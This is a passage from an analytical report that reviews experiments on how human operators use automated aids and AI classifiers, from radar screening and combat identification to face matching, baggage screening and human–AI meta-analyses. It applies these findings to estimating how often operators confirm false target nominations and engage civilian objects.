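Fulkerson (1980) found a similar limit. His observers searched radar images for missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions. The aid always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false ones. Only the aid with one false cue was significantly better than no aid. But Fulkerson set the limit at four, because the results with four false cues did not differ significantly from the results with one. This is weak support for a limit of four, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. Observers said that more than four false cues distracted them and that too few made them uneasy.

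The classifier in the running example nominates 95 civilian objects and 45 targets, or about two false cues for each correct one. This ratio lies between the level that helped in 1986 and the level that did not. To reach one false cue per correct cue when 5% of objects are targets, with a hit rate of 0.90, the classifier would need a false alarm rate of 4.7% and a d' of 2.95. If only 1% of objects were targets, it would need a d' of about 3.6. The comparison is rough, because the 1986 study counted false cues per image and the example counts them over a whole area. Still, a classifier much better than the 1986 screener could give its operator a list of similar quality if it searches where targets are rarer.

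Other studies in the review by See and colleagues found that aids helped more consistently. In three experiments around 1990, people named the class of a ship in an infrared image, with aids that were right between 50% and 90% of the time. People were more accurate with an aid at every level of reliability, although the gain from the 50% aid was not significant in the experiment that also limited viewing time. With seven classes of ship, a guess is right 14% of the time, so an aid that is right half the time provides a lot of information, but the same aid would provide none in a yes-or-no task. Reliability figures are therefore not directly comparable across these studies.

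Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) used two aids, both with a hit rate of 90%. One had a false alarm rate of 10%, like the example classifier, and the other 40%. About half of the objects in their simulated scenes were targets. People did better with either aid than without one. When half of the objects are targets, about 31% of the weaker aid's designations are wrong, but 89% would be wrong in the area with 50 targets and 950 civilian objects.

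The same experiment varied the supporting information. People did best with a ranked display of the three closest matches for each object when the aid was accurate, but worst with that display when the aid was inaccurate. In a later experiment by two of the researchers, decisions took about 25% longer with an aid.

### Camouflaged soldiers and a test of over-reliance

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) deals with devices that send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target and identify it as a friend if the right signal comes back. The experiment was a detection task in which participants looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain, with aids that were right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Dzindolet concluded that over-reliance (misuse) was more common than under-reliance (disuse) at all three levels of reliability.

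The test behind this conclusion compares two error rates. Errors on pictures that the aid got wrong count as over-reliance, because the person accepted the aid's mistake, while errors on pictures that it got right count as under-reliance, because the person rejected good advice. By this test, people rely on the aid too much if the first rate is higher.

An ideal operator also fails this test. The table applies the contingent criterion model's formulas to the example operator, whose d' is 1.68, on a balanced set with equal costs.

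| Aid is right | Ideal operator's errors when the aid is right | Ideal operator's errors when the aid is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the time | 14% | 27% |
| 75% of the time | 7% | 43% |
| 90% of the time | 2% | 68% |

By the test, this operator over-relies on every aid, and most on the best one, although no other use of the labels would produce fewer errors. An operator who moves the threshold only half the ideal distance for the 90% aid gives the aid too little weight but still counts as over-reliant, with error rates of 7% and 43%. If the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the difficulty of the pictures, the two rates are equal only for an operator who ignores the aid completely. If the aid fails on the hard pictures, even that operator counts as over-reliant.

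The finding therefore shows that the aid influenced people, and leaves open whether the influence was too strong.

A different procedure gave the opposite result. In *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (2002), Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe had people judge the pictures first and then choose whether to rely on their own answers or the aid's. People tended to choose their own. *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, treats both tendencies as established.

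Part of the contradiction comes from the measurement, since the earlier test would have counted almost any influence as over-reliance. The order in which people see the aid's answer and give their own probably matters too. People who have already answered have a judgment to defend, while people who see the aid's answer first may look at the picture less carefully. An operator who receives a nomination sees the classifier's answer first, so experiments where people answer first may underestimate how often operators go along with a classifier.

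### Friend or unknown

Devices that identify friends differ from a target classifier in that a reply from a friendly soldier's transponder is strong evidence, but silence is ambiguous, because the figure may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose that transponders answer from 80% of friends and never from anyone else. If half of the figures are friends and the rest are enemies, one silent figure in six is a friend. If nine figures in ten are friends, 64% of the silent ones are friends, and a shooter who treats silence as "enemy" will be wrong in most cases. The device does not help identify civilians, who carry no transponders.

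Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested two devices that help soldiers identify friendly forces, for Defence Research and Development Canada. Twenty-four volunteers, mostly researchers and students, played an infantry soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies. In one condition, a light on their rifle turned blue when they aimed at a friend. In another, they could call up a map showing the positions of friendly soldiers. Both devices raised the hit rate, cut the rate of shooting at friends, and increased d' compared with no device. The two devices did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

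These devices worked perfectly. In a second experiment, with another 24 volunteers, the researchers made the map lag ten seconds behind events. The hit rate stayed above 90%, but volunteers shot at friends much more often. Bryant and Smith report a strong shift towards shooting and no significant change in d'. Under their printed formula for c, positive values indicate a strict threshold, but they interpret positive values as lenient. Under either sign convention, more shots at friends with an unchanged hit rate mean a more lenient threshold.

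Volunteers made as many of these errors when warned about the lag as when not warned. A friend who has walked on for ten seconds no longer stands where the map puts him, so the map shows an empty space where the volunteer sees a figure. A volunteer who knows the map is late still cannot tell from it who the figure is. The block with the warning always came second, so practice could have hidden a harmful effect of the warning or exaggerated a helpful one. Even so, the warning did not bring errors back to the level of the working map.

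In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a Virginia Tech study, 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and threat targets. They wore goggles that dimmed their vision to different degrees, and their rifles carried an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they engaged, and the effect depended on how well they could see. Neither reliability nor dim vision significantly changed how many threats they missed, though a study of 12 soldiers could have failed to detect a moderate effect. The pattern still resembles the delayed map results, in which failures of an aid that identifies friends led mainly to errors on friendly targets.

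Bryant and Smith's warning described a fault, whereas Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave some participants more usable information by telling them how reliable the aid was. These participants relied on the aid more appropriately than those who had to work out its reliability for themselves. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) found that participants in simulated combat relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability than when the two appeared separately. Displays that used a random mesh of dots gave better sensitivity than pie charts, but in a second experiment with brief still scenes, the advantage held only for less reliable aids. Bartlett and McCarley found no such gain from cue format in the dot task. "More appropriately" here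 means closer to the ideal threshold than another group, not necessarily at it.

Reiner and colleagues (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, tested 28 soldiers in an immersive virtual environment. The system highlighted human figures, and the soldiers had to detect each figure and identify it as friend or enemy. Highlighting improved detection, mostly at night. The researchers also made the system more likely to detect one side than the other, so a highlight meant to aid detection also gave information about identity. For example, if a system highlights 90% of enemies and 60% of friends, a highlight multiplies the odds that a figure is an enemy by 1.5, and the absence of one divides them by four.

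The trained soldiers shifted their thresholds in the direction of the system's bias, but by too little. The models predict this sluggish adjustment, and students showed it in the dot task. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about a known bias. A target classifier could acquire the same kind of bias if its training images contain many vehicles of one army and few of another. Its operators would then need to know the hit rate and false alarm rate for each kind of vehicle, not just a single accuracy figure.

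### Tank icons on houses

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared false alarms with misses directly. They worked with the US Army's night vision laboratory, but their 140 participants were students and online workers. Participants clicked on every tank in a series of grassland scenes while a simulated system placed tank icons above objects. The system's errors were all misses for one group, so some tanks had no icon, and all false alarms for the other, so some houses had one. Each participant worked with six levels of reliability, from 25% to 100%, and completed nine scenes without icons.

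People using the system that missed tanks never did worse than they did on their own. They spent longer on each scene and found the unmarked tanks themselves. Even a few icons on houses, however, made people miss more tanks than they did without any icons. People who saw these false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people using the system that missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Both effects were larger for distant objects. The people who saw false icons also spent less time on each scene as the number of false icons grew, and Monfort and colleagues think they gave up.

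The second group missed tanks even though the system had marked every one correctly. A person who clicked on every icon would have missed none. The person and system together therefore missed more tanks than the system alone would have, though the researchers compared the pair with unaided people.

The design weakens the result because the researchers held the total of tanks and marked houses at 36 per level, so tanks became rarer for this group as the system became less reliable. There were 36 tanks at 100% reliability, but nine tanks and 27 marked houses at 25%. Searchers become stricter about reporting targets when targets are rare, so they miss more. But stricter searchers should also make fewer false alarms, and this group made more, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation.

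If the result holds for operators who check nominations, it is a reason not to loosen a classifier's threshold on the grounds that a person will check its output. The calculation for the loosened classifier assumed that the operator kept confirming 98% of correct nominations. Monfort and colleagues' participants missed more real tanks as the number of false marks grew, so in practice that 98% could fall while the number of civilian objects on the list rises. Participants also rated the two kinds of system about equally trustworthy, although one harmed their performance much more, so their trust ratings did not show which system was more harmful.

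Monfort and colleagues accept that soldiers in combat would be more motivated than students, but argue that soldiers who must concentrate for hours also have lapses of attention, and have them sooner when the task is hard.

### The pair against the aid alone

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, analysed data from 126 online participants who steered a ship on a radar-like screen among six others. One of the six was hostile and either hunted or shadowed the participant's ship. All six made about a quarter of their moves at random. Participants moved up to 35 times, watched how the other ships responded, and then identified the hostile ship and whether it was hunting or shadowing. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship whose moves best fitted hunting or shadowing.

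Participants were right about half the time without the aid and 75% of the time with it. The aid alone was right 87% of the time. Without that last figure, the study would have shown a gain of about 25 percentage points, but not that participants using the aid did worse than the aid alone.

The 12-point gap between participants and the aid needs correcting because participants had to name both the ship and its behaviour, while the aid's score seems to refer only to the ship. Participants who chose the right ship also named the right behaviour 93% of the time. If the 75% counts only trials in which both answers were right, participants chose the right ship in about 81% of trials, about six points below the aid.

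The agreement figures support this. Participants agreed with the aid in 87% of all trials and in 71% of the trials where it was wrong, so in every 100 trials they rejected about nine correct answers and four wrong ones. Even if they had found the hostile ship every time they rejected a wrong highlight, they would have been right in about 82 trials, still fewer than the aid. These counts are approximate because they come from averages over people, but the overrides clearly reduced accuracy overall.

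These participants agreed with 71% of the aid's mistakes, but they would have done better by agreeing with it every time. The test used for the camouflaged soldiers would still count their behavior as over-reliance. Patton and colleagues also gave half of the participants a sentence explaining each highlight, such as how many of the last 15 moves had fitted shadowing. The explanations raised trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but did not change accuracy or agreement.

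The aid's 87% accuracy also depended partly on when participants stopped. Its accuracy rose with the number of moves, and in simulations levelled off at 94% after about 24. Participants stopped after 16 moves on average with the aid and after 20 without it. Stopping earlier saved time but gave the aid less evidence. Something similar could happen in targeting if a confident nomination leads an operator to stop watching a vehicle earlier. A test that scores the classifier on a fixed length of video would not measure this loss.

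When the researchers removed the aid for the last two trials, participants did worse than they had at the start. Two trials per person is a small sample, but participants had not gotten better at the task by practicing with the aid. This matters if a classifier can fail or an enemy can jam its sensor.

Military professionals may lean further towards human judgment. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, tested 37 student pilots and 37 pilots and navigators with experience supporting ground troops in combat. On each of 64 trials, participants had five seconds to choose between two satellite images that placed the target in different locations, one from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

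When the human and the AI had the same stated reliability, the students chose the human's image in 60% of trials, which was not significantly more than half, and the experienced aircrew chose it in 71%. When the AI had the higher stated reliability, the students still chose the human's image in 37% of trials and the aircrew in 28%. When the human had the higher stated reliability, the students chose the AI's image in only 24% of trials and the aircrew in only 11%.

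The researchers had balanced the images so that neither looked more like the target. The stated reliability was therefore the only useful evidence, and an ideal participant would always have followed the source with the higher figure. If exactly one image is correct, a source that is 90% reliable is right 79% of the time when it contradicts one that is 70% reliable. The experiment gives no joint error rate, because Marchand and colleagues measured preferences and no choice was right or wrong. It suggests that experienced aircrew may give a classifier's track record less weight than it deserves when the classifier and a human observer disagree about a target. This may not hold in operations, because the participants knew it was an exercise and saw only a stated percentage, rather than working with the system for months.

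### Old aids and present classifiers

The aids in these experiments span more than forty years, and none resembles a current target classifier. The 1997 aid marked bright spots and could not distinguish launchers from trucks. The 2023 aid counted ship movements. Most of the others were simulations in which the experimenters chose the error rate. Current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled images to recognize vehicle types, and they attach a score to each label. The US Army is developing systems for soldiers that use machine learning to detect and identify threats.

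As classifiers improve, it matters more to compare the pair with the classifier alone. Suppose the example operator works with a classifier that is right 99% of the time, and 500 of 1,000 objects are targets. The classifier alone makes 10 errors. The pair makes 9.9 if the operator moves the threshold the ideal distance, but about 21 if the operator moves it half that far, as the participants in the dot task did. The operator alone makes 200 errors, so a trial of the older kind would show that the aid had cut errors by nine-tenths, but not that the operator had doubled the classifier's errors.

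If the classifier's accuracy falls to 70% in the field, the operator's performance without the aid becomes the right benchmark again. A trial needs to measure both the operator alone and the classifier alone, since its designers may not know beforehand which will score higher.

The operator also has a benefit that the balanced set doesn't show. In the area with 50 targets, the 99% classifier would nominate nearly all of them along with about ten civilian objects. An ideal operator with a veto would reject about four of those ten and lose about two targets, which is a net gain if the two kinds of error count equally. A stricter classifier threshold would do better without an operator, engaging 48 targets and one or two civilian objects, if the bell curves are accurate that far into their tails.

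None of these experiments could have measured that gain. Every radar image in the 1997 study contained a launcher. Participants in Patton and colleagues' study knew that one ship was always hostile. Bryant and Smith sent a friend and an enemy along each path, so half of the figures were enemies.

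## Evidence from other checking tasks and pooled studies

Border officers check whether a facial recognition system has matched a traveller to the right passport photograph. Baggage screeners check the objects that software marks in X-ray images, and doctors check an AI's reading of a scan. In each case a person accepts or overrules a machine's label, much as an operator accepts or rejects a target nominated by a classifier. Many studies of these tasks had more participants than the military experiments, and many report the machine's score without a person, so readers can compare it with the score of the person and machine together.

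### Face matching with a 95% accurate system

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, showed 160 online participants pairs of photographs of strangers and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Participants judged 40 pairs alone, then 40 pairs with a simulated recognition system's answer on the screen. They knew the system was right 95% of the time. It was wrong on one matching pair and one pair of different people.

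Participants were right 82.2% of the time alone and 91.3% of the time with the system, but they would have been right 95% of the time by always accepting its answers. Based on the reported averages, they corrected about 1.1 of the system's two errors but overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers.

There was very little to gain. Under the contingent criterion formulas, an ideal operator with the average participant's skill would have been right 95.7% of the time, overturning fewer than 1% of the system's correct answers and accepting about 75% of its wrong ones. Participants overturned 7% of the correct answers and accepted 44% of the wrong ones. An operator who moves the threshold half the ideal distance, as people did in the dot task, would overturn 4% and accept 45%.

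Working alone, participants misjudged 22% of the pairs that the system got wrong. When they saw the system's wrong answer, they misjudged 44%. This matters for predicting how often an operator will confirm a false nomination, because an estimate based on the participants' unaided errors would have been half the true rate.

Although the average stayed below 95%, 74 of the 160 participants matched or beat the system: 37 scored exactly 95%, 22 scored 97.5% and 15 made no errors. Some of this was luck, because a single pair changes a score by 2.5 points. But if everyone had corrected errors and overturned correct answers at the average rates, only about 48 people would have reached 95% and about three would have scored 100%. The actual numbers are well above these, so participants differed in these rates.

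The 74 were already better at the task, averaging 85.7% alone, compared with 79.2% for the rest. Participants who trusted the system more than themselves also tended to do better with it, though the correlation was modest (0.29). Carragher and colleagues suggest that both skill and trust are necessary, because a skilled person who distrusts the system overturns its correct answers and a trusting person without skill accepts its mistakes. Even the successful participants were much less accurate alone than the system.

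Employers who want to select such people would have to test them, because participants' confidence in their face matching was unrelated to how well they matched faces on their own. Many did foresee that they would lower the system's accuracy, since 127 of the 160 predicted an aided score below the 95% they had just read about.

### Baggage screening

In Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley's *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, participants searched coloured X-ray images for knives. Their results came closest to the coin-flip model. The three experiments differed in when the aid's answer appeared, how certain participants were about what to look for, and how common knives were, but performance was similar in all three. The participants' poor use of the aid therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular set-up.

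*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified airport screeners with 30 students who had never done the job. Half of each group had an aid that could mark guns and knives, and the other half worked alone. The aid was right 75% of the time. It marked something in every bag that contained a weapon, but sometimes it marked the wrong item. Its other errors were false alarms on harmless bags.

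| | d' without aid | d' with aid | Agreed when aid said "target" | Agreed when aid said "no target" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 1.15 | 1.49 | 58% | 88% |
| Certified screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 | 76% | 96% |

The aid helped the students but made almost no difference to the screeners' sensitivity. With 15 people in each group, the evidence that the aid's effect differed between the groups is only suggestive (p = 0.06).

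The screeners did not use much of the information the aid offered. An ideal operator with their skill would have reached a d' of about 2.7 even if all of the aid's failures had been false alarms, provided that the aid's errors were unrelated to the operator's. But Chavaillaz and colleagues had told participants only that the aid might sometimes fail, so the participants did not know that a "no target" message was always right. They could also switch the aid off, and three of the 15 screeners did so for the whole session.

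Chavaillaz and colleagues interpret the screeners' higher agreement with the aid as a sign that they judged its reliability better. Agreement is a poor measure of that judgment, because two good detectors often agree even if neither pays attention to the other. The d' and c of the groups without an aid imply that screeners working alone passed about 94% of harmless bags and students about 89%. The 96% and 88% in the last column are therefore close to the rates expected if both groups had ignored the "no target" message. An operator's overall rate of agreement with a target classifier has the same weakness, and is hard to interpret until someone separates the correct nominations from the false ones.

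The screeners with the aid were also more lenient (c = 0.17, against 0.43 for those without it). They found about 84% of the weapons instead of 76%, but stopped 9% of harmless bags instead of 6%.

### What the pooled studies found

A single experiment may reflect an unusual task or display, so researchers combine the results of many experiments in a *meta-analysis*. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

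The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to *Hedges' g*:

g = (average performance of the pair − average performance of the baseline) / standard deviation

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. A g of −0.23 means that the pair did worse than the baseline by 0.23 standard deviations. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is 2.3 points. In the face matching experiment, the pairs fell 3.7 points short of the system, and their scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so g was roughly −0.54.

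| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People usually did better with an AI than without one, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. For tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as an operator does with a nomination, the difference between the pair and the better party was −0.27. Showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answer made no significant difference, which fits the results of the dot experiments.

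The contrast in the last two rows is the most useful result for a confirmation step. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

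Signal detection theory offers a simpler explanation for the hotel reviews. If these were balanced two-way choices, fully combining the person's evidence with the AI's would have raised accuracy from the AI's 73% to only about 73.4%, even if the two sets of evidence were unrelated, so people could do little except lower it. For the birds, the same formula gives a ceiling of 86%. The pairs exceeded it, so the AI's mistakes must have fallen disproportionately on photographs that people found easy. Some participants also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on the type of case they were judging, which may have helped them find its mistakes.

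People who give the machine too little weight would produce the same contrast. In the trust-ratio calculations, an operator who moved the threshold half the ideal distance did better than either the unaided operator or the classifier alone when the classifier was the weaker of the two, but worse than the classifier alone when it was the stronger.

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) automated the whole procedure in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers, extract their results and update the pooled estimate as new work appeared. As of October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. Pairs did better than people alone (g = +0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g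 = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI and excludes simple classifiers, so the 2024 analysis is closer to the case of a target classifier. The 2026 figures are also less certain than their intervals suggest, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in largely separate bodies of research.

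### How to read the averages

Results differed greatly between experiments. Meta-analysts measure this with *I²*, the share of the variation between results beyond what chance would produce in limited samples. It was 97.7% for the 2024 comparison with the better party and 93.8% for the 2026 one, so the average g of −0.23 or −0.35 is a poor forecast for any particular system. Which party was better alone explains some of the variation, but Vaccaro and colleagues say that much of it remains unexplained.

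"Worse than the better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because the researcher picks the better party after seeing both scores. When the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck, which makes it harder for the pair to match. An organisation that has to choose in advance doesn't have those scores, and a classifier that led in testing may not lead in a new theatre. If law or policy rules out letting the machine act alone, the relevant comparison for deciding whether to introduce it is with people alone. Published studies may overstate the pair's advantage in that comparison, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs in 2024 that journals favour studies in which AI helps people.

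Most of the experiments score overall accuracy, which counts all errors equally. A pair that follows the both-yes rule makes more errors on the balanced set than the classifier alone, so a meta-analysis would record it as a loss. But the pair engages 10 of the 500 civilian objects, while the classifier engages 50. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping a person who reduces rare but grave errors even if average accuracy falls. They recommend scores that weight each error by its severity. For a weapon, the pair would also have to beat a stricter classifier, and overall accuracy can't show whether it does.

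The pooled experiments may also understate what trained people can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment had 30 trials in one session and no practice, and participants learned whether their answers were right in only 10 of the papers. Compared with the better party alone, human–AI pairs had a g of +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference is uncertain (interval −0.01 to 0.69), and none of the 74 papers varied feedback within one experiment. Wiczorek and Meyer did vary it, and their students gained much more from a good aid when they learned their results.

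The gap was wider where the AI explained its answers, with g at +0.30 when people also got feedback and −0.31 when they did not. Explanations may help only people who can find out when they are wrong. Operators who seldom learn what a rejected nomination was would be closer to the group without feedback.

### A second person to break ties

If people handle a machine's advice badly, one remedy is to hide it from them. In the tie-breaking arrangement that Berger and colleagues prefer, neither the first person nor the tie-breaker sees the machine's answer. The result is the majority answer of two people and a machine, but the second person judges only the cases where the first person and the machine disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that this does at least as well as a majority vote among people, even when human and machine errors are correlated, as long as the machine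 is as accurate as the people.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines and other cases. They simulated the arrangement by taking judgments that people had made without AI, pairing them in every possible way and applying the tie-breaking rule. Overall, the simulated decisions were 4.45 percentage points more accurate than those of people who had received the AI's advice.

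Four of the datasets are medical, and all four involve practising doctors.

| Dataset | Gain over AI advice (points) | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Colonoscopy, 10 experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, 11 less experienced doctors | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |

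The gains came from people's reluctance to change their minds. When the AI correctly contradicted the first person, a tie-breaker agreed with the AI in 71% of cases, whereas people advised by the AI switched to its answer in 34%.

The same mechanism let through more of the AI's errors. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, tie-breakers accepted its answer 53% of the time, compared with 20% for advised people. The AI tended to make mistakes on cases that people also found hard, so tie-breakers often made the same mistakes. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI contradicted the first person correctly in about 210 and wrongly in about 130. Tie-breaking accepted roughly 78 more correct AI answers than advice did, and roughly 43 more wrong ones. Tie-breaking recognised positive cases better than advice did in all ten datasets, but negative cases better in only five.

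The net gain depends on the classifier contradicting the operator correctly more often than wrongly, and among nominations of rare targets it doesn't. In the area with 50 targets and 950 civilian objects, the example operator, judging independently, would reject about 85 of the classifier's 140 nominations, and the classifier would be wrong about 76 of those, which are civilian objects. The next table applies the measured rates to this area. The results are only illustrative because the rates are averages over both kinds of AI error in other tasks.

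| Arrangement | Targets engaged (of 50) | Civilian objects engaged (of 950) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operator who receives the label as advice | 39 | 34 |
| Second operator breaks ties, at the measured rates | 42 | 59 |
| Second operator breaks ties, all errors unrelated | 43 | 34 |
| Both operators must confirm, all errors unrelated | 29 | 4 |

The most accurate arrangement engages three more targets than advice does, but also 25 more civilian objects. When false alarms are the more serious error, a second operator helps more by checking the nominations the first operator confirmed than by rechecking those the first rejected. Real operators' errors would be correlated, so the four civilian objects in the last row are a best case.

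### Combining scores instead of answers

Tie-breaking uses only yes-or-no answers. If people rate how sure they are, a computer can combine their rating with the machine's score. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, did this for 73 people, from students to professional forensic examiners, who had rated 84 pairs of faces without help. The researchers put the machine's similarity scores on the same scale as each person's ratings and took the plain average of the two.

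Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The machine's AUC was 0.947. Averaging a person's scores with the machine's improved on the better of the two only when their AUCs differed by less than about 0.092, so a person with an AUC as low as about 0.855 could still improve on the machine's accuracy. Averaging everyone with the machine raised the mean AUC to 0.962, but 18 of the 73 combinations were worse than the machine alone. Using the machine's score alone for people outside the limit raised the mean to 0.969 and removed those losses.

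On a second test, with 184 people and a machine that scored 0.958, the limit was a gap of 0.188. The theory accounts for both limits fairly well. In terms of d', the weaker of person and machine had to reach 65% of the stronger one's value in the first test and 43% in the second. The equal-weights formula gives 41% when errors are unrelated. A correlation of about 0.37 between the person's evidence and the machine's would explain the 65%. Phillips and colleagues chose each limit using the same answers they then scored, so the gain from selecting people is probably somewhat smaller than they report.

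Combining scores also requires the machine's confidence to indicate whether it is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on questions about facts, long documents and deception. A computer then chose between the human and AI answers by comparing how confident each was, and it was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the computer could not find those questions because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. A target classifier that gives high scores to its mistakes would cause the same problem.

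### Carrying the results over to targeting

The dependence on relative ability is the result most likely to hold for targeting, because it follows from the formulas and appears with faces, hotel reviews and the pooled experiments. An operator who looks at the same picture as a much better classifier is like the people judging reviews. An operator who knows that a clinic moved into the building last week is closer to the people judging birds, because that knowledge helps on cases the classifier is likely to get wrong. People in these experiments had no separate information of that sort, so the results can't be used to estimate how much it would help.

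People's tendency to accept more of a machine's errors when they can see its answer should carry over too, although the doubling in the face experiment may not. Participants in that experiment had no time limit and knew the system's accuracy, and half of their pairs were matches. Selecting operators by testing them on the relevant imagery also seems sound, since skilled people did better in both face studies.

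Independent judgment is hard to transfer to a veto-only arrangement. The operator sees only objects the classifier has nominated, so hiding the label doesn't conceal the classifier's decision. To get an independent judgment, designers would have to mix in objects that the classifier had passed over, and the operator would have to spend time on them.

Airport screening results are a poor guide to the operator's threshold. A false alarm at a checkpoint leads to a bag search, and a missed weapon may bring down an aircraft, so screeners have good reason to become more lenient when an aid marks an item. For an operator who confirms strikes, the same leniency would put civilians at risk.

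## From test data to an error rate for a weapon in use

An evaluator has to measure the confirmation rates of a particular weapon's operators with those operators, the weapon's classifier and the kind of scene in which the weapon will be used. Experiments on faces and baggage cannot supply these rates.

Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, gave the US Air Force similar advice on behalf of a panel of its Scientific Advisory Board. The panel wanted the service to treat recognition software, sensors, users and operating procedures as one system, and wanted an independent body to certify such systems before purchase, including those that only assist a person. The advice was not a binding test standard, and the software of 2005 was much weaker than today's.

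### Counting what operators confirm

Suppose the evaluator runs the example classifier over scenes with known contents and collects 60 false nominations and 28 correct ones, roughly the mix operators would see in the area with 50 targets and 950 civilian objects. Operators judge all 88 and confirm 22 of the correct nominations and none of the false ones. The 22 correct confirmations matter as much as the lack of false ones, because an operator who rejected everything would also confirm none of the 60.

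Multiplying the two stand-alone false alarm rates would have overstated the combined rate in this example. The operator's unaided false alarm rate of 20% would mean 12 confirmations among the 60 false nominations. In the face-matching experiment, multiplying would have understated the combined rate by half.

A count of zero in 60 doesn't mean that operators never confirm a false nomination. If the true confirmation rate is q, the chance of no confirmations in 60 independent decisions is (1 − q)^60. The 95% upper limit is the q at which this chance falls to 5%:

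upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of false nominations, here 5%. The classifier produces 95 false nominations per 1,000 objects, so a trial with no errors is still compatible with up to about five wrongful engagements in an area with that many objects. Some analysts prefer a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. With no errors, this puts the limit at 6.0%, or 5.7 engagements.

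If operators had confirmed one of the 60, the limit would be 7.7%, or about seven engagements. To lower the limit to 1%, or about one engagement per area, the evaluator would need about 300 false nominations with none confirmed.

The figure of 95 is an estimate, so an evaluator who multiplies it by the confirmation rate has to combine two uncertainties. Counting the errors of the classifier and operator together avoids this. If the 60 false nominations came from 600 civilian objects, the classifier and operator together engaged none of the 600. The upper limit on their joint false alarm rate is then 0.5%, which corresponds to 4.7 engagements among the 950 civilian objects.

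The next table shows how the outcome depends on the true confirmation rate for false nominations. It assumes that operators confirm 80% of correct nominations, so the pair engages 36 targets.

| True confirmation rate, false nominations | Civilian objects engaged (of 950) | Wrong share | Chance that a trial of 60 shows none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 3% | 55% |
| 4.9% | 5 | 11% | 5% |
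| 20% | 19 | 35% | 1 in 650,000 |
| 50% | 48 | 57% | practically zero |

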